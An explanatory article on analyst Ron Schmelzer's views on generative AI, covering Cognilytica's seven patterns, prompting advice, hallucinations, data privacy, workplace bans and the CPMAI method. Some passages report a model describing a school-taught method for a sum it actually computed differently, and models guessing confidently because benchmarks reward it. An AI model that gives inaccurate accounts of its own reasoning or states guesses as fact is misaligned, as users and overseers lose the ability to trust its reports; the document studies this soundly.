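# Ron Schmelzer on generative AI, ChatGPT and the adoption of large language models

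## Who Ron Schmelzer is and how he describes generative AI

Ron Schmelzer is a technology analyst, podcaster and company founder who has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. That year, he and Kathleen Walch started Cognilytica, a research and training firm, and they co-hosted its podcast, AI Today, until 2025. He speaks mainly to managers, project leaders and business owners, who have to decide whether and how to use AI at work. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many of those decisions have been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request.

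### Career and commercial interests

Schmelzer came to AI from business software. According to Cognitive World's author profile, *Ron Schmelzer*, he earned a degree in computer science and engineering at MIT and later an MBA at Johns Hopkins. He ran an early internet company, VirtuMall, from 1994, and founded ChannelWave, which sold software to large firms. He then founded ZapThink, an analyst firm that covered ways of building large computer systems from smaller services, and sold it in 2011. He also ran TechBreakfast, a series of morning events where young companies showed their products. Walch worked with him there. In autumn 2024, she recalled on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala of the software firm SAS, that AI products began appearing in large numbers at these events around 2016 and 2017, which gave the two of them the idea for Cognilytica.

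The firm began by analysing the AI market but soon moved into training, because its founders found that clients had no method for running AI projects. The founders developed their own, CPMAI (Cognitive Project Management for AI). Schmelzer was meanwhile writing for the trade press. The Org's profile, *Ron Schmelzer*, dates his work for TechTarget from 2017 and for Forbes from 2018. TechTarget's *Ron Schmelzer* lists an article from October 2020 on GPT-3, an OpenAI model released more than two years before ChatGPT. By autumn 2024, by his own count, AI Today had 470 episodes and well over 100,000 downloads a month.

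The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body that certifies project managers, bought Cognilytica in September 2024. According to PMI's *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), the purchase included the training courses, the certification and the podcast, and both founders joined PMI's staff. Schmelzer has since moved on. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Today Podcast* lists the last episode with both hosts in July 2025 and episodes hosted by Walch alone that October and November. Schmelzer now runs Scalebrate, which offers content, tools and a community to very small businesses that want to grow using AI and automation, and hosts Exponential Scale, a podcast for the same customers.

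Schmelzer has a commercial interest in much of what he says about AI. He sold AI research and training for seven years, and he now sells help with scaling small businesses. Both businesses benefit when customers believe that AI matters and that they can't manage it without help. This gives him a reason to warn about AI as well as to promote it. On Pondering AI, he said that 80% of AI projects fail while explaining why Cognilytica had developed a method that it then sold. He gave no source for the figure, which may be right but needs support from someone who does not profit from it.

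It is not always clear which views are Schmelzer's alone, because he and Walch wrote and hosted together for years, and much of the work under his name is also under hers. The Pondering AI transcript is useful partly because it shows which of them said what.

### The basic terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. *Intro to GenAI*, an explainer from the University of Central Florida (UCF), outlines the training procedure. The model predicts the next piece of text in a passage, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts itself to improve later predictions, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

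The pieces of text are called tokens, and a token is often a word or part of a word. If someone types "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To use invented numbers, it might give perhaps 85% to "tea", 10% to "coffee" and tiny fractions to everything else. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces a whole essay this way, one token at a time. Because the program often picks partly by chance, the same request can produce different answers.

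A prompt is the instruction a person types, together with any material that goes with it, and prompt engineering is the practice of improving prompts. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact. The model produces it by the same procedure as a true statement. For example, a model asked for the birth year of an obscure painter may give a year simply because a year usually follows such a question.

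Schmelzer told Nevala that an LLM is "really just trying to predict tokens". He uses the DIKUW pyramid, a ranking that rises from data to wisdom, to argue that such a model stops short of understanding.

### The seven patterns of AI

Cognilytica's main tool for sorting AI projects is older than ChatGPT. Walch dates it to around 2018 or 2019, and Cognilytica's *Patterns of AI* (2019), a podcast episode from August of that year, already treats conversation as one of seven kinds of AI system. The fullest account that Schmelzer has signed is by Walch and Schmelzer (2024), in *Understanding the Seven Patterns of AI*, and the seven are these:

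1. Hyperpersonalization. The system builds a profile of one individual and keeps refining it. A lender might use such a profile to judge a borrower one-to-one, in place of a generic credit score.
2. Conversational and human interaction. The system exchanges speech, text or images with people, or helps people communicate with each other. Chatbots and translation tools belong here.
3. Recognition. The system finds and labels things in unstructured material such as photographs or sound recordings. Software that reads handwriting is an example.
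4. Pattern and anomaly detection. The system learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them, as a bank's fraud detection does.
5. Predictive analytics and decision support. The system forecasts an outcome and a person decides what to do about it. A shop might forecast demand before it orders stock.
6. Goal-driven systems. The system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned in this way.
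7. Autonomous systems. The system perceives its surroundings, decides and acts with little human intervention. The usual example is a self-driving car.

The scheme doesn't address whether a given product counts as AI. Walch explained on Pondering AI that the term has been around since 1956 and still has no commonly accepted definition, so arguments over it tend to be unproductive. Asking what a system is for is more useful to a team. A retailer that wants fewer returned parcels, for example, gains nothing from settling whether its current software is "really" AI. If it decides to forecast returns, it knows it needs past orders and a test of forecasting accuracy. If it wants to talk customers through their choice of size, it needs product information and a way to check answers. It may also find that a simple size chart would be enough. The founders valued the scheme for this practical use,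 and in Cognilytica's *Seven Patterns of AI* (2022), an episode released two days after ChatGPT, they presented the patterns as a way to shortcut AI projects.

Cognilytica also claims, in *Revisiting the Seven Patterns of AI in 2024*, that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the seven patterns at the core of its definition of AI, as part of the European Union's AI Act. This is overstated, at least for the Act. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and it does not list the seven patterns.

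Walch puts LLMs under the conversational pattern, and the joint article does the same with generative AI in general, by which it means systems that create text, images, audio or video for a human audience. Cognilytica thus widened one of its seven categories instead of adding an eighth. This works well enough for a chatbot or a tool that drafts emails, but it fits the scheme awkwardly because the patterns are supposed to sort purposes, and an LLM is a technology. For example, an insurer that uses an LLM to search claims for signs of fraud is detecting anomalies, which needn't involve conversation.

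The difficulty grows with AI agents. *Meet the AI agents of 2026*, a newspaper commentary (Branch, 2026), defines an agent as software that plans and carries out tasks autonomously, makes decisions and uses digital tools to pursue a defined goal with minimal human oversight. For example, a user might ask an LLM-based agent to get them to Chicago by six on Thursday. The agent discusses the request in ordinary language (conversational), remembers that the user avoids early flights (hyperpersonalization), reads a scanned hotel receipt (recognition), estimates which connection is likely to run late (prediction) and buys the ticket (autonomous). If its developers trained it by rewarding completed bookings, it is also goal-driven, and so fits six of the seven patterns.

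Walch and Schmelzer write that most real applications combine patterns. For example, a chatbot that helps people choose a product needs the conversational pattern for the dialogue, hyperpersonalization for the recommendations, and perhaps prediction to anticipate what the customer will want next. Each pattern has its own data requirements and tests, so a project manager should treat them as separate but connected pieces of work. This is sound advice for a product assembled from parts, but in the Chicago agent one model may do the talking, the reading and the estimating, with no recognition component for a separate team to build. The team should still test the receipt reading and the delay estimates separately, and test the agent's power to spend money most carefully.

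The agent example also shows how loosely the patterns are defined. Recognition and prediction are tasks, while "goal-driven" describes a way of learning and "autonomous" describes how much a human is involved. The article says the human stays in control in the predictive pattern, so the agent's delay estimate is decision support if the user reads it, but not if the agent rebooks the flight unasked. The article also excludes exchanges between machines from the conversational pattern on the grounds that they do not rely on human language, but two LLM agents can negotiate a meeting time in English.

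UX Magazine's *Random Acts of Intelligence* describes agents better. In its account, the seven patterns existed in isolation for years, and after ChatGPT developers could layer the conversational pattern on top of the others. People would then reach the rest of a system through an LLM. This still understates the role of the Chicago agent's language model, which also chooses the flights. The seven patterns remain a good set of questions to ask at the start of a project, but they are becoming outdated as a classification of what LLMs do.

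### What generative AI changed

Schmelzer's main claim about generative AI is that now "pretty much anybody can pick up a tool and do something with AI". In 2017 and 2018, he said on Pondering AI, it took teams of data scientists and machine learning engineers to make an AI project work. He called this change the big revolution. He expects most people to encounter AI inside programs they already use, through the small sparkle icon in a document that offers to write a paragraph or make a picture. On AI Today in December 2023, he and Walch had already predicted, as one of their trends for 2024, that generative AI would get embedded in everything.

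Schmelzer told Nevala that ordinary users will see capabilities and few obstacles, while the people who build the tools still run into the old ones: missing data, poor data, or a problem that never needed AI. The specialists' work has largely moved to the companies that train the models. Someone who wants a summary of a meeting no longer needs a data scientist, but a hospital that wants to develop a new system for reading its scans very probably does.

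Figures that PMI published when it bought Cognilytica support the same conclusion. In a survey of 500 project professionals in 12 countries, roughly two in five said they used generative AI in more than half of their project work, and PMI reported that this group had grown by 86% since January 2024. Few of them are likely to have been machine learning engineers. However, PMI announced its own AI products on the same day, and project managers who answer a survey about generative AI may be keener on it than office workers in general. The survey is still decent evidence that non-specialists had adopted the tools, though it did not measure whether their projects went any better.

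### The 2023 podcast series

The main record of Schmelzer's early response to ChatGPT is the Generative AI series of AI Today, six episodes that he and Walch released between 30 August and 13 November 2023. The series began nine months after ChatGPT became public. The first episode covered how LLMs work, and its description includes the question of what the technology means "at an organizational level", which later episodes return to. The second, on 13 September, covered image generation and diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. It can then start from pure noise and clean it up step by step into an image that matches a prompt.

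The third episode ran 45 minutes, far longer than any of the three that followed. Cognilytica's *Foundation Models, Fine-Tuning, and Domain-Specific LLMs* (2023) gives its subject as how to make large language models do what their users want. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Fine-tuning is one way to adapt it. A law firm, for example, can continue the training on a smaller collection of contracts, which shifts the model's predictions towards the language of contracts. A domain-specific LLM is one adapted this way for a single field.

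Two episodes on what can go wrong came next, before the hosts discussed putting the technology into products. The first covered general drawbacks and challenges. The second was blunter. Cognilytica's *How to Avoid Getting Screwed with Generative AI* (2023) warns of relying too much on the technology, losing jobs to it, building it into systems where it does not belong, and being lured in by low or free prices that later rise. The pricing risk is the least common of these in general discussion of AI and the most useful to a business, because a company that has rebuilt its work around one supplier's model will find it expensive to leave when prices rise. The hosts returned to the problem in February 2024, with an episode about organisations that embed other companies' models in their products and have little insight into them or control over them.

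The series closed with Cognilytica's *Implementing Generative AI in production* (2023), on how to put generative AI into apps and products that real customers use every day, rather than just trials. Its description calls generative AI a tool like any other technology, though Schmelzer would describe it as a revolution a year later. In 2024 he and Walch turned to practical use with a run of AI Today episodes on prompt engineering.

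## Why language models make mistakes and what their users must do

Schmelzer argued that language models find patterns without understanding them and predict tokens instead of calculating, so the people who use them have to supply the critical thinking. The podcast's advice on prompting is based on this view, which he explained most fully on Pondering AI, in the episode *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch* (20 November 2024).

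### The argument from the DIKUW pyramid

DIKUW stands for data, information, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, and each level is harder to reach than the one below it. A shop's till records are data. A report of daily umbrella sales is information. In Schmelzer's account, knowledge is a pattern that carries over to new data, such as umbrellas selling on wet days, and he puts machine learning at this level. Someone with understanding would also see why the pattern holds. They could work out that a new covered walkway from the station will cut umbrella sales even when it rains, though no past record shows this happening.

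Many versions of the pyramid go straight from knowledge to wisdom. Schmelzer includes understanding between them because he thinks nobody reaches wisdom without it, and because he believes machines stop just short of understanding. He told Nevala that machines would probably not be good at critical thinking or common-sense reasoning "for a while".

The pyramid alone can't establish this, since it has no test for whether a system has reached a given level. If a model correctly predicted the walkway's effect, one observer could credit it with understanding and another could say it had found a subtler pattern. Schmelzer's case therefore depends on his two examples, counting letters and doing sums, where anyone can check the answer.

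### Counting letters and adding numbers

ChatGPT at the time would answer that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. Schmelzer said this happened because the model doesn't understand that the user wants it to count letters.

A simpler explanation is that language models process text as tokens rather than letters. Before text reaches the model, a program cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry", which the model receives as, say, 4102 and 19877. Those numbers don't show that the first token contains one r and the second contains two. The model can only have learned the spelling indirectly, from other text in its training data, and people seldom write down how many r's a word has. Someone who had only heard the word spoken would have similar trouble, even if they could count.

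The problem persisted after the interview. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times in May 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three every time, and other companies' models gave answers as high as seven.

A model can get around the difficulty by first spelling the word out, which gives each letter its own token. OpenAI had trained o1, then its newest model, to write out intermediate steps like this before answering. Schmelzer said o1 had "supposedly" fixed the strawberry problem by adding reasoning, and he took this as a clue that models needed an extra level. He was right about where the technology was going. But o1 was still a language model that produced one token after another, so if it could reason, predicting tokens does not rule out reasoning.

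Schmelzer's arithmetic example has a similar weakness. He said a language model will usually get a long sum wrong because it treats the numbers as words. He compared this to looking up the answer "in a really big dictionary", where it probably won't be.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic have since studied how a model works out a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released a month before Schmelzer's interview came out. The researchers built an approximate copy of it from more interpretable parts called features. Each feature becomes active in response to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They used the copy to form a hypothesis about how the model reached an answer, then tested the hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

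To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

The last-digit features are a dictionary of sorts, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a lookup table. The table is very small, because there are only a hundred ways to add two single digits, and most people know them by heart too. The model combines this table with an estimate, so it can add numbers even if that particular sum wasn't in its training data. The same 6-and-9 feature also helps it predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model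 could also use one result to calculate another. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it used 9 as an intermediate step and answered 27.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present their successes. Their work therefore can't show how often or how well models calculate, but it does show that a model of the kind Schmelzer described could calculate while predicting tokens. His practical advice was sounder than his explanation, since a calculator was still safer for a long sum in 2024.

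When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, but their tracing had found that it used a different method. A user who asks a model to justify an answer may therefore get a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model produced it. The steps may still be worth reading, because the user can check whether they are correct.

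### Why models give false answers

A language model that can calculate may still produce a made-up birthday. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to both main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, or never, the model has little information to predict it from. The paper derives a minimum error rate from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training data is true.

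Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But most of the tests they use to judge progress give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses every time, gets ten more right and scores 70, with no penalty for its 30 false statements. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would score 40. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is zero with no penalty and one half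 with a one-point penalty.

The arithmetic is correct, although a company that sells language models has an interest in blaming the tests, and developers choose which tests to train for. It also improves in one respect on Schmelzer's account, which attributes false answers to a missing level of understanding and so implies that users would have to wait for a different kind of machine. If false answers come partly from incentives, developers can reduce them now by rewarding models for declining to answer.

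### Reasoning and false answers in late 2026

Machine reasoning has gone far beyond what Schmelzer expected. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search it got 46.

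The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be correct.

Other tests give similar results for the best models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts re-graded models' work and found faulty evaluations and leading benchmarks close to saturation, meaning the best models now get nearly everything on them right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and solve problems there. That is much closer to what Schmelzer meant by reasoning than a physics calculation is.

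Some of the weaker models still made the sort of mistake he had in mind. One problem in TheoPhysEval required solvers to adapt published equations from a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two models found the right paper but used its formulas unchanged. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of adaptation more directly, with 43 problems about what follows when the conditions of a known theory change. Without outside material, five models solved between 19% and 74% of them. Most did better with tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

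Chandra and colleagues also found, in their own experience, that models were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related question when stuck. They still want human experts to set the direction. Schmelzer described a different role for people, which was to make up for a machine that can't reason.

False answers have been slower to go away. *AA-Omniscience*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of 6,000 factual questions that rewards accuracy and penalizes bad guesses. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, the point at which right and wrong answers balance. The best score then was 13 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put Google's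 Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

Even very knowledgeable models give many false answers. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but an overall score of only 43. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%.

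The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 50% means it gives 20 wrong answers and declines the other 20. A rate of 10% means it gives four wrong answers and declines 36. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost every question. In the same results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to be a good source of knowledge. Buyers should therefore look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

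Developers can reduce the number of false answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that Google model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, though Google may have done this by some means other than rewarding the model for declining to answer. Schmelzer is still right that users have to check what they get, but his reason is outdated, because the main risk now is that a very capable model may answer when it should decline. The physics results add a complication he didn't foresee, since a user who disagrees with a strong model may be the one who is wrong. A feeling that an answer looks odd is therefore only a reason to start checking, which has to mean consulting a source or redoing the calculation.

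### What a better prompt can do

On Pondering AI, Schmelzer blamed users when their requests produce generic results, saying "it's not the machine's fault". Fields (2026), writing for Vanderbilt University, likewise says that a chatbot's output depends directly on what users put in, and adds that they must still analyse and criticise the result.

The practical advice is in AI Today's *Prompt Engineering Best Practices* (2024), a six-part series by Schmelzer and Walch that ended on 8 May 2024. Its first episode described language models as big "text predictors" and recommended a formula in which the user gives the model a role, a task and a format for the answer. Suppose a dental practice is raising its prices. A weak prompt would be:

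> Write an email to our patients about the price increase.

The formula, with some facts added, produces something like this:

> You are the office manager of a small dental practice. Write an email to our existing patients. From 1 March a check-up will cost £62 instead of £55, because we now open on Saturday mornings. Anyone who books before that date pays the old price. Use plain language and at most 120 words. Do not add reasons, offers or dates that I have not given you.

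The weak prompt leaves the model to supply the price, the date and the reason. It will probably fill the gaps with whatever such emails usually contain, such as rising costs and thanks for the patients' loyalty. The picture of a text predictor works well here, because a request with no details specific to the business tends to produce a generic reply. Most of the improvement in the second prompt comes from the facts, which have no separate slot in the formula, while the role probably matters least.

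Schmelzer is a little hard on users here, since many people don't know what a model needs from them. The series covered one remedy, the "flipped interaction", in which the model asks the questions. The office manager could tell the model to ask for whatever information it needs before writing.

For larger jobs, AI Today recommended prompt chaining, which splits a task into a series of prompts. To summarise a long lease, for example, a tenant could ask the model for every clause about repairs, with page numbers, then for a summary of those clauses, and finally for a comparison of the summary with the clauses. Newer models do much of this splitting on their own, but the page numbers still let the tenant check the summary against the lease.

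The hosts also recommended "hack and track", which means experimenting with prompts and recording the ones that work in a spreadsheet. They suggested columns for the task, the prompt type, the model, the date and who wrote the prompt. This advice is still useful because models change so often that last year's best prompt may be unnecessary or even harmful. A column for errors found in the output would make the spreadsheet a better record.

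Prompting has become a less specialised skill. In 2023, companies promised prompt engineers salaries of $200,000, but by May 2025 Fortune (2025) was describing prompting as a skill everyone needed, no longer a job.

### What a better prompt cannot fix

A prompt can't reliably stop a model from guessing when it lacks the answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

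Giving the model the missing facts helps more. The prompting series recommended plugins, which connect a model to current information or to a program that does calculations. In January 2024, AI Today also devoted an episode to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Both remedies depend on their source material. If the dental practice's price list is out of date, the model will quote the old price even if the prompt is good.

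Someone therefore has to check the result. On Pondering AI, Walch warned against taking the first answer at face value and described people who had sent out documents that still said "insert company name here". She also said that AI is "probabilistic, not deterministic", so it will never be 100% accurate. Her advice is good, but her explanation conflates repeatability with accuracy. A developer can make a model's answers much more repeatable by setting it to pick the most likely token every time, but the model may then repeat the same false birthday, so getting the same answer twice is poor evidence that it is right.

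Checking a model's output also takes knowledge. The University of Arizona's *Integrating Generative AI into Workflows* (2026) warns that simply writing a prompt and taking the response often fails in high-stakes or specialised work, where subject knowledge and good judgement remain essential. This limits Schmelzer's claim that almost anybody can now do something with AI. Someone who doesn't read Polish can ask for a Polish translation but can't tell whether it is safe to send.

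Work seems to be shifting towards checking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. The Center for Engaged Learning's *Unlocking the Link Between Generative AI Confidence and Critical Thinking Skills* summarises the result as a move from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to supervising them. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, so it can't show how well they verified anything.

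When a company offers a chatbot to the public, the people who read its answers are often the least able to check them. Walch gave two examples. Air Canada's website chatbot, meant to answer customers' questions at any hour, gave wrong answers, and the airline lost the resulting case in a small claims court. A New York City chatbot gave out false information about tenants' rights, including advice that was against the law, and the city got bad press for it. Tenants ask such a chatbot about the law because they don't already know it, so telling them to think critically or write a better prompt would not help much.

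The organisation has to do the checking instead, and keep doing it. Walch's rule is that AI is never "set it and forget it", because models decay and data change over time. A language model does not wear out on a server, but an airline may change its refund policy, or a supplier may replace the model with a newer one. The airline could test the chatbot on a few hundred real questions with staff-approved answers, before launch and after every such change. For questions about refunds, where a wrong answer could put the airline in court, the chatbot could show the customer the policy itself.

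## Data privacy, company bans and the use of language models at work

Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a contract also gives the contract to the company that runs the chatbot. On Pondering AI, Schmelzer said people are right to ask where the provider keeps their data, whether it trains models on that data, and whether it keeps it confidential.

### What OpenAI does with users' data

How OpenAI handles text entered into ChatGPT depends heavily on the type of account. If an accountant pastes a client's tax return into ChatGPT from a personal account, OpenAI stores the text on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world. A limited number of its staff and contractors may read the text for reasons such as investigating abuse or handling legal matters. OpenAI tells consumers not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

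OpenAI may also train its models on the conversation unless the accountant has opted out. Even then, if the accountant clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

OpenAI offers business customers better terms, promising in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on their data by default. Eligible customers on some plans can also choose to store data in one of ten places, including Canada and Japan. ChatGPT Business includes the promise about training but not the choice of storage location. OpenAI offers regional processing only in the US and Europe, so a Canadian firm could store its files in Canada and still have them processed abroad.

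Confidentiality also depends on the courts. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations even after users deleted them. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered personal accounts, the Team plan and most companies that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their text. The obligation ended that September, but OpenAI said in October that it would keep some of the data dating from April to September. A customer with very sensitive material should therefore prefer a provider that never stores it to one that promises to delete it.

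These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own conduct. Outside auditors have examined some of its controls, but customers can check little themselves. Schmelzer's three questions are still the right ones to ask, and a manager also needs to know which accounts the staff are using.

### Whether bans work

Some companies respond to these worries by banning ChatGPT. Schmelzer called this impractical. He said a company can block the website, but AI is also built into PowerPoint and Excel, and no company will give up those programs to get rid of it.

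A company can, however, keep Excel and remove the AI. Administrators can block Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, or assign it to chosen people or groups, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Google turns on its Gemini assistant by default in services such as Gmail and Drive, but administrators can switch it off for individual services and departments.

The controls are awkward, though. According to Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps*, an administrator must add the user to a special group, which can take 24 hours to work, and the user must also change settings in each program. Turning Copilot off through Microsoft's privacy settings also disables text predictions in Word and automatic image descriptions, according to a different answer on Microsoft's site. In Google's apps, someone who can't use Gemini in Drive may still be able to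 ask Gemini in Gmail about a Drive file.

Some administrators can't find a working way to turn off built-in AI features. Bereket (2026), in *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, described unticking a privacy setting and uninstalling the separate Copilot app, and still finding the assistant in the Office programs. In early 2025, 9to5Google reported that some of Google's business customers seemed to have no way to turn off Gemini. Schmelzer was wrong that companies have to choose between Excel and a ban, but he was right that a ban takes much more than blocking a website, because someone has to keep up with every program that gains an AI feature.

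Walch made a different argument, that people will use the tools "under the radar" if their employer bans them. This is plausible because the accountant who saves an hour on a letter has a good reason to keep using them, and can do so on a phone outside the office network. Hidden use also makes the data problem worse. If the firm has no business account, anyone who ignores the ban will probably use a personal one, where OpenAI may train on the client's tax return.

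Walch gave no figures. Widespread use of unapproved tools would not prove her point, since people also use them at companies without bans. Testing it would require a survey of what staff had pasted into the tools at similar companies with and without a ban. A ban might reduce the total amount of confidential text that leaves a company but make the remaining cases riskier. A narrower rule seems better for most firms. The accountancy firm could pay for business accounts, allow staff to draft letters with them, and forbid anyone to upload a tax return until the partners have checked the terms.

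### Who gains from the time saved

People also resist AI at work because they fear losing their jobs. Schmelzer observed that workers dislike hearing that tools will replace a whole job category, but are happy to automate part of their own work. He gave the example of someone with eight hours of work who gets two of them back. He called this a split between what AI offers the individual and what it offers the organisation.

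The split is over who gets the time AI saves. If four people each save two hours a day, their employer gains eight hours, or one person's working day. It could let all four go home early, give them more work, or dismiss one of them. Workers can't tell from the software which of these will happen. They may also have a reason to keep quiet about the time they save, which would lead them to hide their AI use even without a ban.

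Walch's answer was augmented intelligence, which means using AI to help people do their jobs better instead of replacing them. She gave the example of someone who spends three hours a day summarising meetings and could hand that work to an AI tool. She said senior leaders should repeatedly tell staff that they do not intend to replace them or cut headcount by 10%.

Nevala, the host, replied that staff would sometimes be justified in being sceptical. Managers would have to prove that they meant what they said, because much of the publicity around AI and its commercial incentives suggests the opposite.

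Her objection is strong. Walch also wanted companies to discuss return on investment whenever they discuss AI, and a lower wage bill is one of the easiest returns to measure. A company can even keep a promise not to dismiss anyone and still shrink its workforce by not replacing people who resign. "Augmented intelligence" describes a good way to use AI, but the term can't reassure anyone until the employer commits to something staff can check, such as filling every vacancy in the department for two years or letting people keep half the time they save.

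### The six phases of CPMAI

Schmelzer thinks many organisations are "throwing stuff at the wall" when they adopt AI. Cognilytica's CPMAI method, which dates from 2018, is meant to prevent this. It extends CRISP-DM, an older method for data-mining projects, and has six phases. A furniture shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers might go through them like this:

1. Define the problem. The shop reads a month of messages and finds that half ask when a delivery will arrive. A tracking page might answer those without any AI. The chatbot's job becomes the harder questions, mostly about returns and damage.
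2. Find out what data the problem needs. The chatbot needs the returns policy, the product details and past messages from customers. The team discovers three versions of the returns policy, which disagree about sofas made to order.
3. Prepare the data. The manager decides which policy is correct and withdraws the others. Someone removes names and addresses from the old messages.
4. Choose the technology. The team picks a ready-made language model and connects it to the policy and product details. Ordinary software looks up delivery dates, since that needs no language model.
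5. Test it. Staff try the chatbot on old messages and compare its replies with what the shop should have said. They include cases it ought to pass to a person, such as a customer whose child has been hurt by a collapsing shelf.
6. Put it into use. The shop gives the chatbot to a small share of customers first, reads its conversations and fixes what goes wrong.

The order matters because, if the shop had bought a chatbot first, it might not have discovered the three returns policies until customers began quoting them.

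As an example, Schmelzer told a story about the AI researcher Andrew Ng. According to him, Ng's team built a system that analysed radiology images very well at Stanford Hospital. It failed terribly at an older hospital down the street because the machine there was older and the staff followed slightly different protocols. Schmelzer blamed the process, since neither the people who built the system nor its technology had changed.

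He suggested that the team might have started with the poor-quality images, but that could have produced a system that worked on old machines and failed on new ones. A safer approach would have been to ask in the second phase which hospitals would use the system, collect images from several of them, and reserve one hospital's images for testing. The story is second-hand and has no figures, but it shows why a test on familiar data can mislead.

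CPMAI suits a ready-made language model less well. Ng's team could decide what images to collect because it trained its own system. The furniture shop never sees its supplier's training data, so the second and third phases cover only the shop's own documents. The fourth becomes mostly a choice of supplier and prompt. The strict order also matters less, because staff can build a rough chatbot in an afternoon and learn from its mistakes before they tidy any documents. This is a sensible experiment as long as customers don't see the chatbot.

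Testing matters as much here as it did in radiology. Staff who write their own test questions will probably write tidy ones, but a customer may write "leg came off AGAIN, want money back not another one" and attach a blurry photograph. A shop that tests only tidy questions repeats the mistake made at Stanford.

### Dependence on another company's model

The shop also depends on a supplier that can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. According to the description of AI Today's February 2024 episode on this problem, a company using OpenAI's models can't see the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also couldn't run those models on its own computers.

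The episode proposed open-source models as an alternative. Their advantages, according to the description, include less dependence on one supplier, better data security, lower costs and more transparency. The drawback is that large models need a lot of computing power.

An open model would address Schmelzer's questions about data quite directly, because the furniture shop could keep every customer's message on its own machines. The shop would have to secure those machines itself, which it may do less well than a large supplier, and pay for them even on days with few customers. The gain in transparency is often limited, because many developers publish a model's weights without the data they trained it on. The more dependable advantage is that nobody can change or withdraw a copy the shop already has.

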